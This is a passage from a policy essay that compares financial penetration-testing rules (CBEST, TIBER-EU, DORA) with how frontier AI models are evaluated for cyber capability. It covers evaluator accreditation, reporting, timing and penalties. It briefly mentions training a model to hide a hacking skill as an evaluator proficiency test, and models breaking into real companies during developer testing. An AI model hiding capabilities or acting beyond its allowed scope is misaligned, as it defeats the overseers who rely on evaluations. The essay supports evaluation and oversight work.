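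People with the right skills are scarce, and many already work for developers or their contractors. The approach used in finance reduces this problem because the authority doesn't carry out the attack. The Dutch central bank's test team had nine people. They had to know enough to judge a plan and challenge the testers, but they didn't need to be able to break into a bank. An AI authority could also use hired evaluators. It would still need a few people who could recognise a weak attempt to bring out a model's ability, and it would have to pay enough to keep them.

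The last premise is the hardest to judge. A US executive order of June 2026 asks developers for up to 30 days of access before a wider release, down from 90 in an earlier draft (Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). Open-weight models reach the cyber ability of closed ones after four to seven months, so a one-month wait would use up between a seventh and a quarter of a developer's lead. Defenders would wait too, unless the developer gave them the model early. These delays have to be weighed against the chance that the test prevents a serious attack, and nobody has measured that chance.

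A month seems reasonable for a model that might be able to attack well-protected targets by itself, but too long for one that only matches others already on the market. The authority would also need a deadline, which EU financial law doesn't give it. Without one, the model might be out of date before the test began.

### Accredited testers and separate threat analysts

California and Illinois have each adopted half of what CBEST does. In September 2026, California passed a law under which evaluators can earn an official designation by demonstrating expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers don't have to hire a designated evaluator. Illinois requires the largest developers to have an annual audit from 2028, but has no list of approved auditors. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the Illinois law requires only that auditors be competent and financially independent.

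Combining the two would be simple. Deciding what an evaluator should have to prove would be harder, since requiring five years' experience of testing frontier models for cyber ability would exclude almost everyone. Kalkar and colleagues recommend practical proficiency tests like those for forensic laboratories. For instance, an authority could train a model to hide a hacking skill, give copies to all the applicants and see who finds it. Evaluators should repeat such a test every year or so, because the methods change quickly.

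No AI evaluation appears to separate threat analysts from testers as strictly as the financial rules do. Google DeepMind analysed real misuse and built the tests in the same research project. An evaluator that does both may choose attackers for which it already has a good cyber range, just as a bank's testers may favour attacks they are good at. A national cybersecurity agency could write the attacker profiles instead. This would also suit small evaluators, which can't split the two roles within a team of one or two people.

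### Reporting manipulation, results and repairs

CBEST testers must tell the regulator if a bank manipulates the test, but AI evaluators have no such duty and may have good reasons to keep quiet. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes research showing that people who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

The nearest practice is whistleblowing. The EU's AI Office has a secure inbox where insiders, including engineers and contractors, can report a developer anonymously (Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026)). Illinois will require large developers to set up anonymous internal channels. Reporting through these channels is voluntary, whereas CBEST requires it. To apply CBEST's rule to AI, a law would have to require evaluators to report manipulation, protect them from losing their contracts for doing so, and give developers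 a way to report careless or dishonest evaluators.

Employees also need protection, because they often know what an evaluator should ask about. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 over what it considered improper handling of sensitive information. The researchers dispute this. Mowshowitz notes that the case arose from an outside safety collaboration and could discourage others from talking to evaluators, even if the dismissals were justified. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

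Results rarely reach an authority without passing through the developer. After the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a summary. Illinois may change this, since its emergency management agency and attorney general will receive full audit reports, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. But Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* describes the reports that the state receives as summarised and redacted, so the law's wording may need clarification before 2028. A better rule would require the evaluator to send the same full report to the developer and the authority on the same day.

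Anonymised sector reports would be useful but hard to keep anonymous. The UK regulators could hide 13 assessments among many financial firms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and with four companies a single technical detail can identify one of them. An authority could wait until the companies had repaired a weakness before describing it. It could also name the companies, which would at least let customers compare them.

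Of the financial rules, those on repairs need the most adaptation. They transfer directly to flaws in a model's safeguards, for which the developer should write a repair plan with dates and the evaluator should repeat the attack. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability they found in its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked. A model's hacking ability needs a different kind of plan, because the developer often can't remove it without making the model worse at ordinary programming. That plan would describe who may use the model, which requests the developer will block and how it will notice misuse.

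### What an AI attestation could certify

Kalkar and colleagues propose a public statement for each evaluation that gives its limits and overall result. This is close to an attestation in finance, except that a financial attestation leaves out the result. For a cyber evaluation, the statement should include:

- the exact version of the model, and whether its safeguards were on
- the tools, computing budget and number of attempts
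- the kinds of attack and target that the evaluator left out, with reasons
- any access that the developer refused
- the date or event that ends its validity.

An AI attestation could include more detail about the test result than a bank's, as long as it left out working exploits. Banks keep their results secret partly because criminals could use them. A sentence such as "the model completed six of ten attacks on an undefended network" helps criminals very little, and developers and AISI already publish such figures.

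In one respect, countries should find it easier to recognise each other's tests of AI models than of financial firms. Halden's systems might differ between two countries, but a model has the same weights, and so the same ability, in London and Brussels. AISI and CAISI have already tested Kimi K3 together, though that was an easy case because anyone could download the model.

Closed models raise more difficulties. The US government finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 without publishing it (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in October whether the framework would stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The US order also uses a classified benchmark to decide which models to cover. A foreign authority can hardly recognise a test without knowing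 what it measured. Countries would first have to agree on minimum criteria and on who may see the full report, as the authorities behind TIBER-EU did.

### Timing

A CBEST test takes 9 to 12 months, and an EU bank normally has a threat-led test every three years. AI models change far too quickly for that schedule. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, and by 1 September OpenAI had confirmed that Sol's successor, Astra, had crossed the company's highest cyber threshold.

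AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. If that continued, they would grow about four- to sixfold during a single CBEST test and about 200-fold over a three-year cycle (2^(36/4.7) ≈ 202), so an attestation from the start of the cycle would be out of date well before the end.

Legislators and evaluators have tried or proposed several alternatives:

| When to test | Nearest example | Main weakness |
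|---|---|---|
| At fixed intervals | Annual audits in Illinois; a federal bill proposes assessments every six months | Several models may appear between tests |
| Before each release | The 30-day window in the US order | Too late for models that the developer already uses internally |
| After a gain in capability | The classified benchmark in the US order | Somebody has to measure the gain honestly |
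| Continuously | METR's work inside Anthropic | Evaluators may grow too close to the developer |
| By approving the developer's process | The Illinois audit, which checks compliance with the developer's published framework | A developer can follow a poor process perfectly |

New York's law requires an audit only once, when a developer becomes large enough to fall under the law, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

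Models have broken into real companies during developers' own testing, an important danger that tests before release miss. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessment, with public reports at least every quarter and extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Continuous assessment makes sense for monitoring and security, but a full cyber evaluation on several ranges is too expensive to run all the time and would mostly repeat the previous week's result.

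A trigger based on capability suits cyber tests better than a fixed schedule. If an authority required a new test each time a model's time horizon doubled, a developer would have seven or eight tests in three years on AISI's trend, instead of one. It would have none during a period without progress. But AISI has too few long exercises to measure the time horizon of the best models, so this trigger would already fail. The number of cyber ranges a model can complete would be a more reliable trigger for now, provided the authority kept adding harder ranges.

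The trigger should also apply to new tools and further training, since these can improve a model's hacking ability even if its name stays the same. The developer would do the routine measurements during training, and the authority would need to repeat some of them without warning. Otherwise a developer could avoid a test by measuring badly.

The authority could also approve the developer's process, checking once a year how the developer isolates its test environments, brings out a model's ability and decides when to stop a release. The test after each trigger could then be short, because most of the preparation would already be complete. Finding providers and agreeing the scope can take months under CBEST and TIBER-EU, but an AI authority could do both before the model exists.

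### Who is covered when the weights are public

The only good time to approve an open-weight model is before release, because anyone with enough skill can later remove its safeguards or train it further. A test should therefore include an attempt to do both. In a voluntary precedent, METR reviewed the methods of OpenAI's safety experiments on its open-weight model gpt-oss and made recommendations, to which OpenAI responded.

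The US state laws would miss some important developers. Illinois reserves its heaviest duties for companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A small company that gave away a very capable model might earn almost nothing and so avoid these duties. Although revenue is a reasonable guide to who can afford an audit, it is a poor measure of how much harm a free model could do, so a capability trigger would be fairer here too.

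Anyone who downloads a model and makes it much better at hacking should in principle have the same duties as the original developer. That rule would work against a company selling the improved version, but not against a criminal group.

If a developer is outside the authority's reach, the authority can still test the published weights without permission, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3, and warn banks and other likely targets. This is much weaker than approval because it can't prevent the release. But it requires nothing from the developer and gives defenders time to prepare, which is roughly the purpose of threat intelligence in a bank's test.

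### Penalties

The EU AI Act's maximum fine falls between the lowest and highest national limits under DORA. The last column assumes a company with annual turnover of 10 billion in the relevant currency.

| Law | Maximum fine | Applies from | Company with turnover of 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher | August 2026 | EUR 300 million |
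| California | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 | $1 million to $3 million per violation |
| Illinois | $3 million per violation | January 2027 for false statements, January 2028 for audits | $3 million per violation |
| DORA in Germany | EUR 5 million | January 2025 | EUR 5 million |
| DORA in Sweden | 10% of turnover or EUR 1 million, whichever is higher | January 2025 | EUR 1 billion |

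CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* gives the Illinois figure. For companies that meet the state's revenue threshold, $3 million is at most 0.6% of annual revenue. A developer might easily lose more by delaying a release for a week, so the threat of one such fine is a weak reason to test properly.

An order to change or withdraw a model could harm a developer much more than a fine. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission can restrict a model's market access as well as impose fines. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could be the greater risk.

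In August 2026 the Commission sent developers its first formal requests for information, which covered security and independent external evaluations, among other subjects. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It doesn't appear to have fined anyone under these rules yet.

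As under DORA, these penalties apply to breaches of duty, such as failing to evaluate a model or lying about the results. They should not apply to a high hacking score itself, because that would reward developers who tested their models poorly. A high score should instead lead to restrictions on the model's use, with a fine if the developer ignores them.

### What developers, evaluators and governments want

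Developers support outside review more readily than outside control. Anthropic and OpenAI backed the Illinois law, although TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a draft bill from Anthropic would have the government act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A model that helped criminals rob hundreds of small firms could stay below that threshold.

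Evaluators want firmer rights. METR has called for timely publication and openness about limits on access. Charnock and colleagues would give evaluators the final say over their reports and let them take serious unresolved concerns to the developer's board, and eventually to a government body. Kalkar and colleagues want an official body to decide who qualifies as an evaluator and an arbitrator to make binding decisions on access disputes.

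Governments differ in how much they require of AI developers. The EU already has binding duties, while the UK relies on voluntary access. In the US, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on 29 September 2026 under which developers should have an external auditor and an independent board committee to receive its reports. The accord creates no legal duties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump praised the companies' "self-policing", but the text leaves open the possibility of making the steps law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

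### Objections to official approval

An authority might adopt developers' outlook. Kalkar and colleagues cite research showing that evaluators and developers' staff have close social ties and often agree about which risks matter. Anthropic compares METR's position to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks (UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*). But regulators choose those inspectors, whereas Anthropic chose METR. An authority that assigned evaluators, and changed them regularly as the ECB recommends for banks' testers, would reduce the problem. Frequent changes would be difficult at first because so few evaluators are available.

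Politicians could also capture the authority. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, warned that the US order could let an administration use its role against companies it dislikes. This is plausible, since the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk during a dispute over the use of its models, and CAISI's director lost the job after four days amid reported White House concerns about his ties to Anthropic. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would help. DORA gives firms reasons and an appeal when an authority penalises them, while a secret framework with a classified threshold offers much less protection.

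Verification can also give false assurance. Connecticut's pilot scheme lets companies use a successful verification as supporting evidence in civil cases, so a narrow test could protect a developer against claims by victims of an attack that the test never covered. This is less likely if the attestation lists its gaps and expires with the next major change, although courts and customers would still have to read the details, and many customers won't.

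The authority would also collect dangerous secrets, such as working exploits and ways around safeguards. Attackers already target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. To reduce this risk, the most dangerous material could stay with the developer. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, the evaluators used company devices that never left the building. An official could similarly inspect an exploit on the developer's premises and take away only a description of what it did. This would give the developer more control over the evidence, so the developer should have to preserve the originals in case the authority needs to recheck them.
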